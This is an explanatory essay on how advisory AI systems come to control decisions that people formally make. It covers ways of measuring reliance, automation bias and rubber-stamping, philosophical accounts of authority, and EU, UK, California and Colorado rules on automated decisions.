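# When advisory AI systems acquire de facto authority, and how reliance can be measured

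## What advisory AI systems are and what it means to rely on one

An advisory AI system produces a recommendation, score, ranking or draft, while a person keeps the formal power to decide. Fields that use automated systems for consequential decisions include social benefits, medical diagnosis, recruitment and credit, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a TechDispatch briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor.

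An advisory AI system processes a case, such as a claim, a scan or a job application, and makes a recommendation. A person looks at the recommendation, and perhaps at the case itself, and decides.

Unemployment appeals in the US state of Nevada show the steps in practice. When someone appeals a benefits decision, a state employee called a referee holds a hearing over Zoom. Under the design that Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes, the transcript then goes to an AI tool that the state developed with Google. The tool compares the transcript with earlier cases and with state and federal law and recommends a decision, and the referee checks the findings and the law behind them. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports the timings officials gave in March 2026, shortly before the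 planned launch. The tool can produce a ruling in five minutes, compared with ten minutes to several hours without it, but the referee's review can add ten to thirty minutes. One state senator wondered how much time the tool would save if people still had to review its work.

Organisations have a person make the final decision partly to keep control and partly in the hope of better decisions, since the person and the system may each catch what the other misses. Researchers call it complementary performance when a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. This is hard to achieve, and Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point to many studies in which the pair did worse than the AI by itself.

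### The forms advice takes

Advisory AI systems differ in how much of a decision they leave to the person, who may have to do most of the work or only sign off. A credit score is a single number, and the bank employee who reads it still has to know what score is high enough. A ranking puts cases in order, so a recruiter might open a list of two hundred applicants sorted by predicted fit and start reading at the top. Every applicant is still on the list, but the recruiter may never reach those near the bottom.

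Some advisory systems give more direct advice by recommending an action. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data protection authority, uses the fastest route to work as an everyday example of a choice people hand to an algorithm without much harm. Other systems go further and draft a decision, including the reasons for it. Nevada's tool is one of these.

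The newest form is a proposal that an AI agent submits for approval. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, using other software. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, can present a plan or a single command and wait for the user's approval before acting. A developer may face dozens or hundreds of these requests a day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company has since made an automated check the default for new sessions on several subscription plans, so users in those sessions no longer approve each step unless they choose to.

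The form of the advice determines what counts as following it, and so how reliance can be measured. A driver either takes the suggested route or takes another. A lender can follow a credit score only after someone has set a cut-off. A referee can keep a draft's outcome but rewrite half its reasoning, and so follow it only in part. Most calculations of reliance assume the simplest case, a yes-or-no recommendation that a person accepts or overrides.

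### Trust and reliance

The vocabulary for describing reliance on AI predates today's systems. It comes from aviation and process control, where engineers automated routine work and then found that the people left in charge used the machines badly. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished four terms. Use means that the operator voluntarily turns the automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate whatever they can without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with the remaining tasks.

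False alarms were the usual cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley traced many of them to designers who had ignored how rare the dangerous condition was. If a fault occurs in one shift out of a thousand, and an alarm catches every fault but also rings in 5 percent of shifts without one, it will ring falsely about fifty times for each real fault. An operator who stops listening is right that most of the alarms are false, but will still miss the real fault.

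*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed the research that followed and opened with examples of people trusting automation too much or too little. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a malfunctioning navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. By contrast, some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

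Lee and See's lasting contribution was to separate trust from reliance. Trust is the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. They took from social psychology the idea that beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the machine, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on.

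People can also rely on a system they don't trust. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that someone may think little of a system and still have to rely on it. This can happen when an employer chooses the software. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, likewise defines reliance by whether people act on advice, and cites earlier work in which people accepted advice despite reservations about its source. Lee and See's review describes an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected more of its failures than low scorers did (53.4 percent against 18.7 percent). A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do with the advice.

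Watching has a difficulty of its own. If a caseworker would have approved a claim anyway and the AI also recommends approval, the decision matches the recommendation but owes nothing to it. Guo and colleagues deal with this by counting only the cases in which the two differ. Their reliance level is

Pr(final decision = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ person's own judgement),

that is, how often the AI's view prevails when the person, left alone, would have chosen otherwise. An experimenter can find this out by having people decide first and showing them the advice afterwards. An office that puts the recommendation on the same screen as the file never learns it.

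### When reliance goes wrong

Over-reliance means accepting recommendations one should reject, and under-reliance means rejecting recommendations one should accept. Barot illustrates over-reliance with a psychiatric study in which clinicians chose treatments for fictitious patients, some with a machine's recommendation and some without. The two groups did about equally well overall, and both did worse than the machine alone. But when the machine's advice differed from an expert panel's judgement, clinicians who saw the advice did worse than those who did not. Barot's example of under-reliance comes from forecasting experiments, where participants who had watched an algorithm make mistakes turned to human forecasts instead, even though the human forecasters' error rate was up to twice as high. Barot calls this aversion bias.

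The word "should" in these definitions is awkward. Raees and Papangelis give the usual reading, which defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Many experiments score this by comparing each decision with the correct answer. Guo and colleagues object that such scoring doesn't distinguish people who misjudge how often the AI is correct from people who judge this accurately but still decide badly in a particular case.

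The usual scoring also leads to a contradiction. When a team does worse than the AI alone, it seems natural to conclude that the people should have followed the AI more. Yet researchers who review the same results case by case often find that most of the loss came from accepting bad advice, which they label over-reliance. If a file contains no hint of the AI's mistake, a caseworker who follows a generally excellent tool will get the claim wrong, but it is hard to fault their decision. The sensible standard for appropriate reliance is to follow correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones, as far as the available evidence allows.

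Lee and See distinguish three properties of a person's trust in a machine. Calibration is how well the trust matches what the machine can do. Resolution is how finely the trust separates better performance from worse. Specificity is whether the trust is tied to particular functions of the machine and particular moments. A caseworker who knows that a tool is right nine times in ten, and trusts it to that degree, may still not know which cases it gets wrong.

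Over-reliance is a pattern of decisions, whatever its cause. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the word suggests a cause, and that organisations then respond with training or new procedures that do not address all the mechanisms involved. One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied it by having pilots who were used to electronic cockpit displays fly test scenarios. They described it as a shortcut in which a pilot follows the machine's cue instead of searching carefully for other information.

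They divided the resulting errors into omissions and commissions. In a benefits office, an omission would be a caseworker overlooking a missing payslip because the tool did not flag it. A commission would be a caseworker following the tool's advice to refuse a claim for lack of a local address, even though the address is in the file. In an experiment reported in *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, people did the same tasks with and without an automated aid. The aid itself caused the omission errors, so general carelessness does not explain them. Removing the aid would also have had a downside, because it modestly improved performance on all the events where it did not fail.

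Researchers still disagree about what automation bias is. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses one account that treats it as a mental shortcut and another that treats it as excessive trust. The difference matters in practice because telling people how often a tool fails might correct excessive trust, but it would do little for a tired reviewer who already knows the failure rate and takes the shortcut anyway.

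Rubber-stamping is approving recommendations without a review that could have led to a different decision. It can happen without any bias. A reviewer who has a quota of files and no power to send one back may approve everything despite thoroughly distrusting the tool. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements like this, where a reviewer is formally present but lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement. TechDispatch similarly distinguishes active involvement that improves decisions from a symbolic gesture.

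When the tool is right, a rubber-stamped approval is also right, and someone reading the finished decision could not tell it from a careful one. A referee in Nevada might instead spend the full thirty minutes on a draft, check every finding against the transcript, and sign it unchanged. A high rate of agreement therefore cannot by itself show whether referees reviewed the drafts or rubber-stamped them.

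### Two benefits offices

Suppose two benefits offices, A and B, use the same AI, and each handles 1,000 yes-or-no claims. A panel of experts later determines the correct answer to every claim and finds that, in each office, the AI's recommendation was right for 900 claims and wrong for 100.

Suppose also that staff in either office would get 800 of the 1,000 claims right without the AI. They would get 730 of the 900 claims that the AI gets right, and 70 of the 100 that it gets wrong.

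With the AI in place, the staff of each office override 40 recommendations and accept the rest. Since every claim gets a yes or a no, overriding a wrong recommendation corrects it, and overriding a right one creates a mistake. The offices differ in which recommendations they override.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| AI recommendations that are right | 900 | 900 |
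| AI recommendations that are wrong | 100 | 100 |
| Claims staff would get right without the AI | 800 | 800 |
| Recommendations overridden | 40 | 40 |
| Overrides of wrong recommendations | 38 | 4 |
| Overrides of right recommendations | 2 | 36 |

The figure for the AI's accuracy is plausible. Nevada's contract with Google required a 90 percent success rate, meaning state workers would judge nine in ten of the tool's decisions correct. It is less realistic to assume that there is an expert panel, or that we know what staff would have decided by themselves. Reliance is hard to measure largely because researchers must either obtain those two things or manage without them.

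How far an AI system's advice controls decisions is a separate question from how well people use that advice, and each needs its own evidence. The first question is whether the recommendation settles the outcome, regardless of who has the formal right to decide, and the second is whether following it is warranted. For example, an office could let an excellent tool decide everything, or it could pay close attention to a poor tool and override it in the wrong cases.

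## When a recommendation counts as authoritative

Long before AI tools existed, managers approved proposals they had no time to study. Economists and philosophers have therefore already worked out what it means for an adviser to control a decision that someone else formally makes.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority is de facto authority, although political philosophers use the latter term more narrowly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), a state is a de facto authority if it keeps order and people generally obey it because many of them think it has a right to rule. A credit score can control who gets a loan, and so have real authority, even if nobody thinks it has a right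 to decide.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a manager and a subordinate choose one of several projects, or none. The projects look alike until someone investigates, and some would lose a lot of money. One project would bring the manager her highest profit, B. The subordinate has his own favourite, perhaps because it would help his career. If they choose his favourite, the manager gets αB on average, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how well his favourite serves her interests.

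The manager and the subordinate both investigate. The manager has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the subordinate has probability e. Each can raise their own probability by putting in more effort, but each increase takes more effort than the last. If the subordinate learns what the projects are worth, he recommends his favourite.

A manager who knows what the projects are worth picks her own favourite, whatever the subordinate recommended. A manager who doesn't know approves his proposal, because she might pick something much worse by herself. Her expected payoff is therefore

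E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB − the cost of her investigation.

The subordinate's recommendation determines the decision with probability (1 − E) × e, even though the manager always has the right to overrule it.

The manager will investigate until more effort is no longer worth it to her. She gets B if she knows the answer and eαB on average if she doesn't, so finding out is worth (1 − eα)B. That value shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed (higher e) or as his interests come closer to hers (higher α). She can therefore have good reason to approve his proposal without investigating it.

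An AI tool's recommendations can differ from what an office would want, even though the tool has no career to advance, because it makes mistakes or because its developers built it for another purpose. In the simplest version of the model, α is the probability that the adviser and the manager favour the same option. The AI in the two benefits offices is right about nine claims in ten, so even a perfect investigation would change the outcome of only one claim in ten. If the tool were right 99 times in 100, investigation would change only one claim in a hundred, and checking would be worth a tenth as much. A more accurate tool thus tends to gain de facto authority even if nobody changes the rules or the workload.

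Workload has a similar effect. When one manager oversees many subordinates, the attention she gives to one leaves less for the others. Suppose a reviewer can properly investigate eight files a day, and an AI tool makes a recommendation on every file. If she receives ten files a day, she forms her own view on eight, and the tool's recommendations decide the other 20 percent. If she receives forty, the recommendations decide 80 percent.

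In Aghion and Tirole's model, overload also has an advantage, because subordinates put more effort into finding good projects when their manager is too busy to overrule them. The best-run firm in the model therefore always keeps its managers somewhat overloaded. An office that overloads the people who review its AI tool loses control in the same way but gains no extra effort, since software doesn't work harder when its reviewer is busy.

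Urgency also shifts authority to the adviser. Suppose the manager can investigate a proposal before approving it, but earns nothing from the project in the meantime. If future profits count as much as present ones, she should keep investigating only while

(her chance of learning the answer each day) × (1 − α) × (days of useful life left) > α.

If she has a 10 percent chance per day of learning the answer, and α is 0.8, investigating is worthwhile only while the project has more than 40 days left. She would investigate a 60-day project for up to 20 days and then approve it. She would approve a 30-day project immediately.

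An uninformed manager can still have power if her subordinate can prove what he knows, because she can refuse to approve anything until he shows that his proposal isn't one of the disastrous ones. A benefits office could similarly refuse recommendations that come without supporting documents. But a well-informed manager may choose not to use her power. Aghion and Tirole describe managers who let subordinates have their way in small matters to build a reputation for not interfering, which they distinguish from rubber-stamping.

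The model also leaves out the control that an AI ranking can have by limiting which options a person sees. A manager in the model who investigates learns about every project, but a recruiter who carefully investigates ten shortlisted applicants learns nothing about the 190 whom the software left off the list. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an opinion piece by the company executive Tony Bader, argues that in such cases much of the choice has been made before anyone clicks "approve".

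### Reasons that replace other reasons

Aghion and Tirole's manager defers because she lacks information. People can also defer when they have plenty of information but set it aside. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another person's. He answers that authorities can perform a service by helping people act on the reasons they already have.

McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, quotes Raz's central claim that when an authority tells someone to do something, that is a reason to do it, but the person shouldn't add it to the other relevant reasons. It should "exclude and take the place of some of them". Raz calls this a pre-emptive reason.

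Adding a recommendation to the reasons behind it can mean counting those reasons twice. Suppose, for example, that an AI tool recommends refusing a claim, largely because the bank statements are missing, and an undecided caseworker has also noticed that they are missing. If she treats the recommendation and the missing statements as separate reasons to refuse, she gives their absence too much weight. She should either weigh the evidence herself or use the recommendation in its place.

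Raz was mainly concerned with instructions about what to do. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski applied the idea to belief. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she holds that the fact that an authority believes something is a reason to believe it, and that this reason replaces one's other reasons about the question. She thinks even a GPS system can be authoritative in this way. Baril's *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's book of the same name, draws attention to the further condition that the reason must not depend on what the authority happens to believe. If the authority had believed the opposite, one would have had reason to believe the opposite.

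McMyler doubts that this is really authority. He might copy his neighbour's gardening techniques because she is a better gardener, and even let her judgement replace his own, but he would not be obeying her, since she hasn't told him to do anything. For Raz, authority is a power to give people reasons, normally exercised by doing something like issuing an order. If McMyler is right, a manager who instructs staff to follow a risk score has authority in the full sense, but the score itself does not, even though it may determine the decision.

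Zagzebski also reports a more basic objection from the philosopher Trent Dougherty, who doubts that people can set their own reasons aside at all. She agrees that the psychology needs investigating. An observer who sees only that someone followed a recommendation can't tell whether they replaced their own view with it or gave it enough weight to override their own reasons.

### Three tests and four cases

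These accounts suggest different tests for whether AI advice has authority over a decision. Aghion and Tirole's concern with control suggests a causal test of whether a different recommendation on the same case would have changed the decision. Raz's and Zagzebski's idea of replacing one's reasons suggests a dispositional test of whether the person would comply even if their own evidence pointed the other way.

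An institutional test is whether departing from the recommendation is harder for the person than complying. Aghion and Tirole consider a manager who lets subordinates start projects without asking, but can stop a project later at some loss to herself. She steps in only when she would gain more than she loses, and lets smaller mistakes go. A caseworker who has to write a memo every time she departs from a recommendation has the same incentive to let small mistakes go.

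We can try the tests on some ordinary advice. An accountant adds up a column of figures on a calculator. A caseworker plans to refuse a claim but approves it after a colleague explains the regulation to her. A doctor diagnoses pneumonia, and then a second doctor examines the patient and agrees. A loan officer sees a risk score and has to write a justification if she wants to ignore it.

| | Would different advice have changed the decision? | Would the person comply against their own evidence? | Does departing cost more than complying? |
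|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted calculator | Yes | Yes, unless the answer is absurd | Only the trouble of adding by hand |
| Persuasive colleague | Yes, if the colleague had argued just as well for refusal | No | No |
| Second opinion that agrees | Only if the first doctor would have given way | Unknown | No |
| Score that staff must justify ignoring | Usually | Often in action, though not in belief | Yes |

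The accountant defers to the calculator even though nobody will punish her for rejecting its answer. Her deference has limits. If the total were smaller than one of the figures in the column, she would assume she had mistyped something and start again.

The colleague changes the caseworker's decision, but she hasn't deferred to him. If she would have refused the claim had he told her to approve it without saying why, then his argument made the difference, and she can defend the approval by pointing to the regulation even if she later learns that he knows little about benefits law. Persuasion adds to a person's own reasons, whereas authority replaces some of them. Telling the two apart requires varying the bare recommendation separately from the argument for it. This matters for tools like Nevada's, which produce a draft with reasons, because a referee who checks the reasoning and finds it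 convincing has not deferred in the way that one who reads only the outcome has.

The example of the agreeing second opinion shows why agreement isn't deference. The first doctor had already diagnosed pneumonia, and her diagnosis would have been the same without her colleague. He had control over it only if she would have given way had he disagreed. In that case, their agreement meant only that he had no occasion to use that control.

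The same distinction applies to a referee who signs a draft unchanged. She has handed over the decision if she would also have signed a wrong draft, but not if she would have caught the mistake. It usually takes an experiment to find out which kind of referee an office has.

The loan officer may be sure that an applicant is safe, and still follow the score and turn him down because writing the justification isn't worth the trouble. She is weighing the effort of the paperwork along with her other considerations, so she isn't treating the score as a pre-emptive reason in Raz's sense. She also hasn't let it replace her judgement in Zagzebski's sense, since she still thinks it is wrong. Another loan officer, under the same rule, might write a justification every time she disagrees. The institutional test gives the same result for both officers, even though the score controls only the first one's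 decisions.

The causal test comes closest to the meaning of de facto authority because it is about control over the outcome. The other two better explain why an adviser has control, and so what would change it. For example, dropping the justification rule would make it easier for the reluctant loan officer to reject a recommendation, but it wouldn't affect a caseworker who trusts the tool as completely as the accountant trusts her calculator.

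### Gates and switches

Many organisations answer worries about AI advice by pointing out that a person approves every decision. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, separate two roles that person might play. Human involvement is constitutive if the process can't produce a decision without it, and corrective if the process produces decisions by default and the person can step in to stop or change them. Baum and Laux compare the constitutive role to a gate and the corrective role to a switch.

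If the person reviewing claims goes on holiday, the claims pile up where the office requires a signature, but every claim goes through as the system proposed where the reviewer can only veto. Baum and Laux point out that an older scale of automation levels puts these arrangements on neighbouring steps. On one step the computer acts only if a person approves, and on the next it allows a short time for a veto before acting. They think the two arrangements differ in kind, although the difference appears on the scale as one more increment.

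Requiring a person's signature means no decision can be made without her, but it doesn't give her any influence over what is decided. If a referee signs every draft unread, the drafts still determine every outcome. Baum and Laux say that someone who clicks "approve" without genuine judgement isn't overseeing anything. They reserve the term "human overseer" for a person who is ready and able to monitor the system and intervene to substantially reduce its risks. By this standard, a well-prepared supervisor with only a veto may be a better safeguard than a signature on every file, though the law may not fully accept that.

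According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), an overseer can step in only if they understand the case well enough to see that something is wrong and have enough control to do something about it. Aghion and Tirole's uninformed manager has the control but doesn't understand the case well enough, while a junior caseworker who spots an error lacks control if they cannot send the file back. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm that they are unable to prevent.

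One person can be both gate and switch, such as a caseworker who must approve each claim and also watch for faults in the tool. Baum and Laux think these roles conflict, because taking part in the process can leave her without the distance she needs to criticise it. They suggest having somebody else review the pattern of decisions, or designing the system to flag disagreements between her judgement and an independent benchmark.

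They also discuss people whose judgement has come to depend on the system. A judge who sees a risk score can still reason about the case separately, but a clinician who has long worked with an early-warning system in intensive care may have learned to recognise danger from the system's predictions. She may overrule an alert and still be relying on what she learned from the system. This complicates the dispositional test, because it is hard to say whether she would follow the system against her own evidence when it has shaped what she counts as evidence.

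### When an adviser deserves to be followed

A tool can have de facto authority without this being a fault. According to Raz's normal justification thesis, the usual way to show that one person has legitimate authority over another is to show that the second person would act better on the reasons that apply to them by following the first person's directions than by working things out alone. Zagzebski's similar condition for belief is that following the authority makes one more likely to believe what is true.

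She defends it with Raz's argument about buying and selling shares. An investor who sometimes follows a better-informed adviser and sometimes her own judgement will do worse than one who always follows the adviser. In the two benefits offices, for example, staff judging alone would disagree with the AI on 240 of the 1,000 claims. The AI is right about 170 of those and the staff about the other 70. Staff would get 800 claims right if they kept to their own view whenever they disagreed, and 900 if they always followed the AI.

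But Office A does better than either. Its 40 overrides correct 38 mistakes and create 2, for a total of 936 correct decisions. Office B's overrides correct 4 and create 36, for a total of 868. Raz's argument is sound advice for Office B, where staff can't tell which recommendations are wrong. Office A's staff evidently can, at least some of the time, and would make more mistakes if they always deferred. *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* reaches a compatible conclusion about belief in general, that people should neither always replace their own reasons with an authority's nor always add the authority's to their own.

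Arnon Keren, a critic of Zagzebski, points out that the investor can only sell or not sell, whereas a person forming a belief can also suspend judgement. Suspending judgement may be better than following an expert one disagrees with. Zagzebski replies that the expert can suspend judgement too, and that one can follow the expert in doing so. Her reply depends on the adviser being able to say "I don't know". A tool that must recommend yes or no on every claim can't say that, so its users have a better reason to ask for another document or pass a doubtful file to someone senior.

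Legitimate deference can also be limited in scope. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a workplace manager whose instructions override an employee's view about what would be most efficient, but may not override the fact that a task is dangerous. Similarly, a caseworker might defer to a reliable tool's calculation of a claimant's income from the payslips on file. If the claimant then hands in another payslip, the calculation doesn't include it, so the caseworker has no reason to ignore the new payslip.

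In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Darwall (2011) argues that Raz's justification rests on the wrong kind of reason. Someone might do better by treating another person's directions as binding, but that doesn't show that the other person has a right to direct them. A taxpayer might save money by following a neighbour's advice about every deduction, but the neighbour would have no right to complain if the taxpayer stopped. The objection is persuasive about rights, but it doesn't weaken the case for following reliable advice. An office can have good reason to let an accurate tool settle routine claims without owing obedience to the tool or the company that sells it.

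### Setting a threshold for a purpose

There may be no clear point at which a recommendation becomes authoritative. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the adviser's control can take any value between 0 and 1, with no threshold at 0.5. A person's disposition to defer can also be stronger or weaker. The philosopher Charity Anderson asked whether someone who defers this time, but might very easily not have, is acting on authority, and Zagzebski admitted that she had no immediate answer.

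Authority comes in degrees, but people often have to draw a line on a continuous scale to make a decision. Alcohol impairs driving gradually, for example, and legislators still set a limit because the police need to know whom to stop. An organisation can likewise set a limit above which an AI tool's influence counts as authority, provided it first says what the limit is for.

Suppose an office handles 10,000 claims a year with a tool that gives the wrong recommendation on about 1,000 of them. Extra testing would cost $50,000 a year and let the developers eliminate half of the wrong recommendations. Each wrong decision costs $400 to correct. Whether the testing is worth the money depends on the flip rate, which is the change in the probability of a decision when the recommendation switches from one option to the other.

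If the flip rate is 0.1, correcting 500 recommendations prevents about 50 wrong decisions and saves $20,000. If it is 0.6, the same corrections prevent about 300 and save $120,000. The extra testing saves more than it costs once the flip rate is above 0.25, so when deciding whether to test, the office can treat the tool as authoritative above that rate.

The threshold should depend on its purpose. Adding a sentence to the decision letter to tell claimants that the office used an AI tool takes almost no effort, so a flip rate of 0.02 might be enough to justify it. The office should also measure the flip rate on the kind of claims that matter for the choice. In the testing example, those are the claims the tool gets wrong, and staff as discerning as Office A's will follow the tool less often on them than on the rest.

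## Where the law draws the line between advice and decision

Several laws give people rights when a computer makes an important decision about them, such as the right to find out about it or to have a person reconsider it. Legislators have to decide whether those rights also apply when the computer only recommends. An organisation could escape a law limited to decisions that no person touched by having someone click "approve", but a law that applied whenever someone had looked at a computer's output would cover most of the decisions an office makes.

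Legislators, regulators and judges have drawn lines that serve as working definitions of de facto authority, and these differ a good deal. For example, suppose a recruiter sees that software her company bought has scored a job applicant 41 out of 100, interviews him for 45 minutes and rejects him. Some laws would treat the rejection as her decision, but Colorado's new rules presume that the score influenced it unless the company can show otherwise.

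### "Solely" automated decisions in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based "solely" on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organisations may still make such decisions where a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the outcome.

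In guidelines they revised in 2018, the EU's data-protection regulators rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would let a single signature take any decision outside the article. They require human involvement to be more than a token gesture and to come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies a computer's profiles without any real influence on the result doesn't count. The recruiter counts if the interview could have changed her mind, but not if she interviews everyone and follows the score regardless.

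In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice decided a harder case, in which one company produced the score and another acted on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA to explain her score. The agency replied in part that it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

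The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If the score were only preparation for the lender's decision, the applicant would have nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender would not know how the agency had calculated the score and the agency would not have made the decision. By analogy, the vendor of the recruiter's software might be making decisions about applicants it never meets, if its clients rely on the scores heavily enough.

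The court set no figure for how heavy the reliance must be. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. This is good evidence of strong reliance but doesn't prove it, because some people with low scores also have low incomes, and a bank might have refused them anyway.

Even within a single company, it can be hard to say where a decision is made. In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), Reuben Binns and Michael Veale pointed out that when a process combines automated and manual stages, an organisation can give most people's cases adequate human attention while fully automating the decision for a subset, and an early automated stage can rule out outcomes before any person is involved. If software shortlists ten of 200 applicants and a recruiter chooses among them, someone who examines only the recruiter's choice will conclude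 that a human decided, although the software alone rejected the other 190.

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Parliament also relaxed the rules on when organisations may make such decisions, keeping the tighter limits mainly for sensitive data such as health records. The definition now mostly determines who gets safeguards, and less often whether the decision is allowed.

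The EU's AI Act classes systems that evaluate job candidates as high-risk, but exempts those that don't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, as candidate scoring normally does. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, staying alert to automation bias, and being able to disregard or reverse an output. Because this requirement concerns the software's design, a vendor could meet it in full even if the recruiters using the software never disregard an output.

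### California's exit for human involvement

Rules in two American states take effect on 1 January 2027, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) calls their thresholds vastly different. California's regulations cover automated technology that substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement.

Human involvement has three requirements. The reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, consider it alongside any other relevant information, and have the power to decide differently on that basis. A recruiter who understands the software's score, weighs it against the interview and is free to choose whom to hire meets all three, so the software falls outside the rules.

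California's test is about how she worked, so it doesn't matter whether the score changed her mind. Even if she was leaning towards hiring the applicant until she considered the 41, and would have decided differently with another score, she was involved as long as she analysed the score together with the interview. In that case, the business didn't substantially replace her.

A business covered by the rules must tell people beforehand what type of output the system produces, whether that output is the only factor, and what part a human plays. It must also let them either opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the result, except with some hiring tools that assess only an applicant's ability to do the job and don't unlawfully discriminate. The regulations apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, so many small employers are exempt.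 Colorado's law has no such exemption and also covers nonprofits.

### Colorado's "materially influence"

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced an earlier AI law that never took effect. It covers technology whose output someone uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about a person, in fields that include jobs, housing, lending, insurance and public benefits. Almost any advisory AI system fits that description, but for the law to apply, the output must also "materially influence" the decision.

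That condition has two parts. The output must be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. The second part is close to the causal test of authority, which is whether different advice would have changed the decision.

The legislature also exempted some tools. Calculators are exempt by name, so even someone who relies on one completely has nothing to disclose. Tools used solely to summarise, translate or draft information for human review are exempt too. Software that tidies up a recruiter's interview notes would qualify, but it probably would not if it added a line recommending rejection. A tool like Nevada's, which drafts a ruling and also recommends the outcome, probably would not qualify either.

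In Colorado, a company that uses covered software must give notice that it does so. If the decision goes against someone, the company has thirty days to describe the decision and the part the software played. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and ask for "meaningful human review", which the company must provide as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer needs training, the authority to override, and enough information to understand what the output is for and what went into it. They must consider the primary evidence and not "default to the system output", a requirement that resembles the dispositional test of whether a person would follow the advice against their own evidence. Colorado's review is a remedy after the decision, whereas in California human involvement before the decision takes the software outside the rules.

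Describing the software's role can be hard. The first draft of the state's detailed rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, gave the example of an employer telling an unsuccessful candidate that an automated score counted equally with the interviewers' scores. An employer that uses a formula can easily write this, but the recruiter has no formula and may not know how much the 41 swayed her. Under the draft, a company that could not explain how its software had influenced a decision would still be in breach. The law firm Fisher Phillips made this point in its guide for employers, *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*.

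### The two standards of August 2026

Colorado's legislature let the attorney general clarify what "materially influence" means, including by setting presumptions. In its August 2026 *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, the Colorado Department of Law offered two versions and asked the public which to adopt.

Under both versions, the state would presume that an output such as a score or recommendation materially influenced a decision if the output was about the person concerned, the decision-maker reviewed it before or during the decision (or the company used it to screen what the decision-maker saw), and it was consistent with the outcome. A company could rebut the presumption with evidence. The versions differed on what evidence was enough and on how minor a factor could be and still count.

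| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| An output is too minor to count if | its impact is trifling, trivial or incidental | it is not a substantial factor |
| If other factors mattered more | the output can still count | the output may not count |
| Main evidence for a rebuttal | The decision-maker recorded a judgement before the output was available, never saw the output, or decided against it; or a documented rule, such as a minimum grade average, settled the case | The decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information that fits the outcome, and had the authority and understanding to decide on it |

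In the view of the law blog Byte Back (2026), the main difference was how hard the presumption would be to rebut, and companies with today's workflows would find Standard 2 easier.

The two lists also contain evidence of different things. A judgement that the recruiter wrote down before she saw the score shows what she would have decided without it. A proper interview and the power to hire show that she could have decided by herself, but not that she did.

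A factor can be small and still decide the case. Suppose the company scores the interview out of 80, adds a fifth of the software's score out of 100, and hires anyone who reaches 60. The applicant earns 50 points in the interview and 8.2 from his software score of 41, so the company rejects him with a total of 58.2. A software score of 60 would have added 12 points and got him the job. The software's score can decide the outcome in this way for anyone whose interview mark is at least 40 but below 60.

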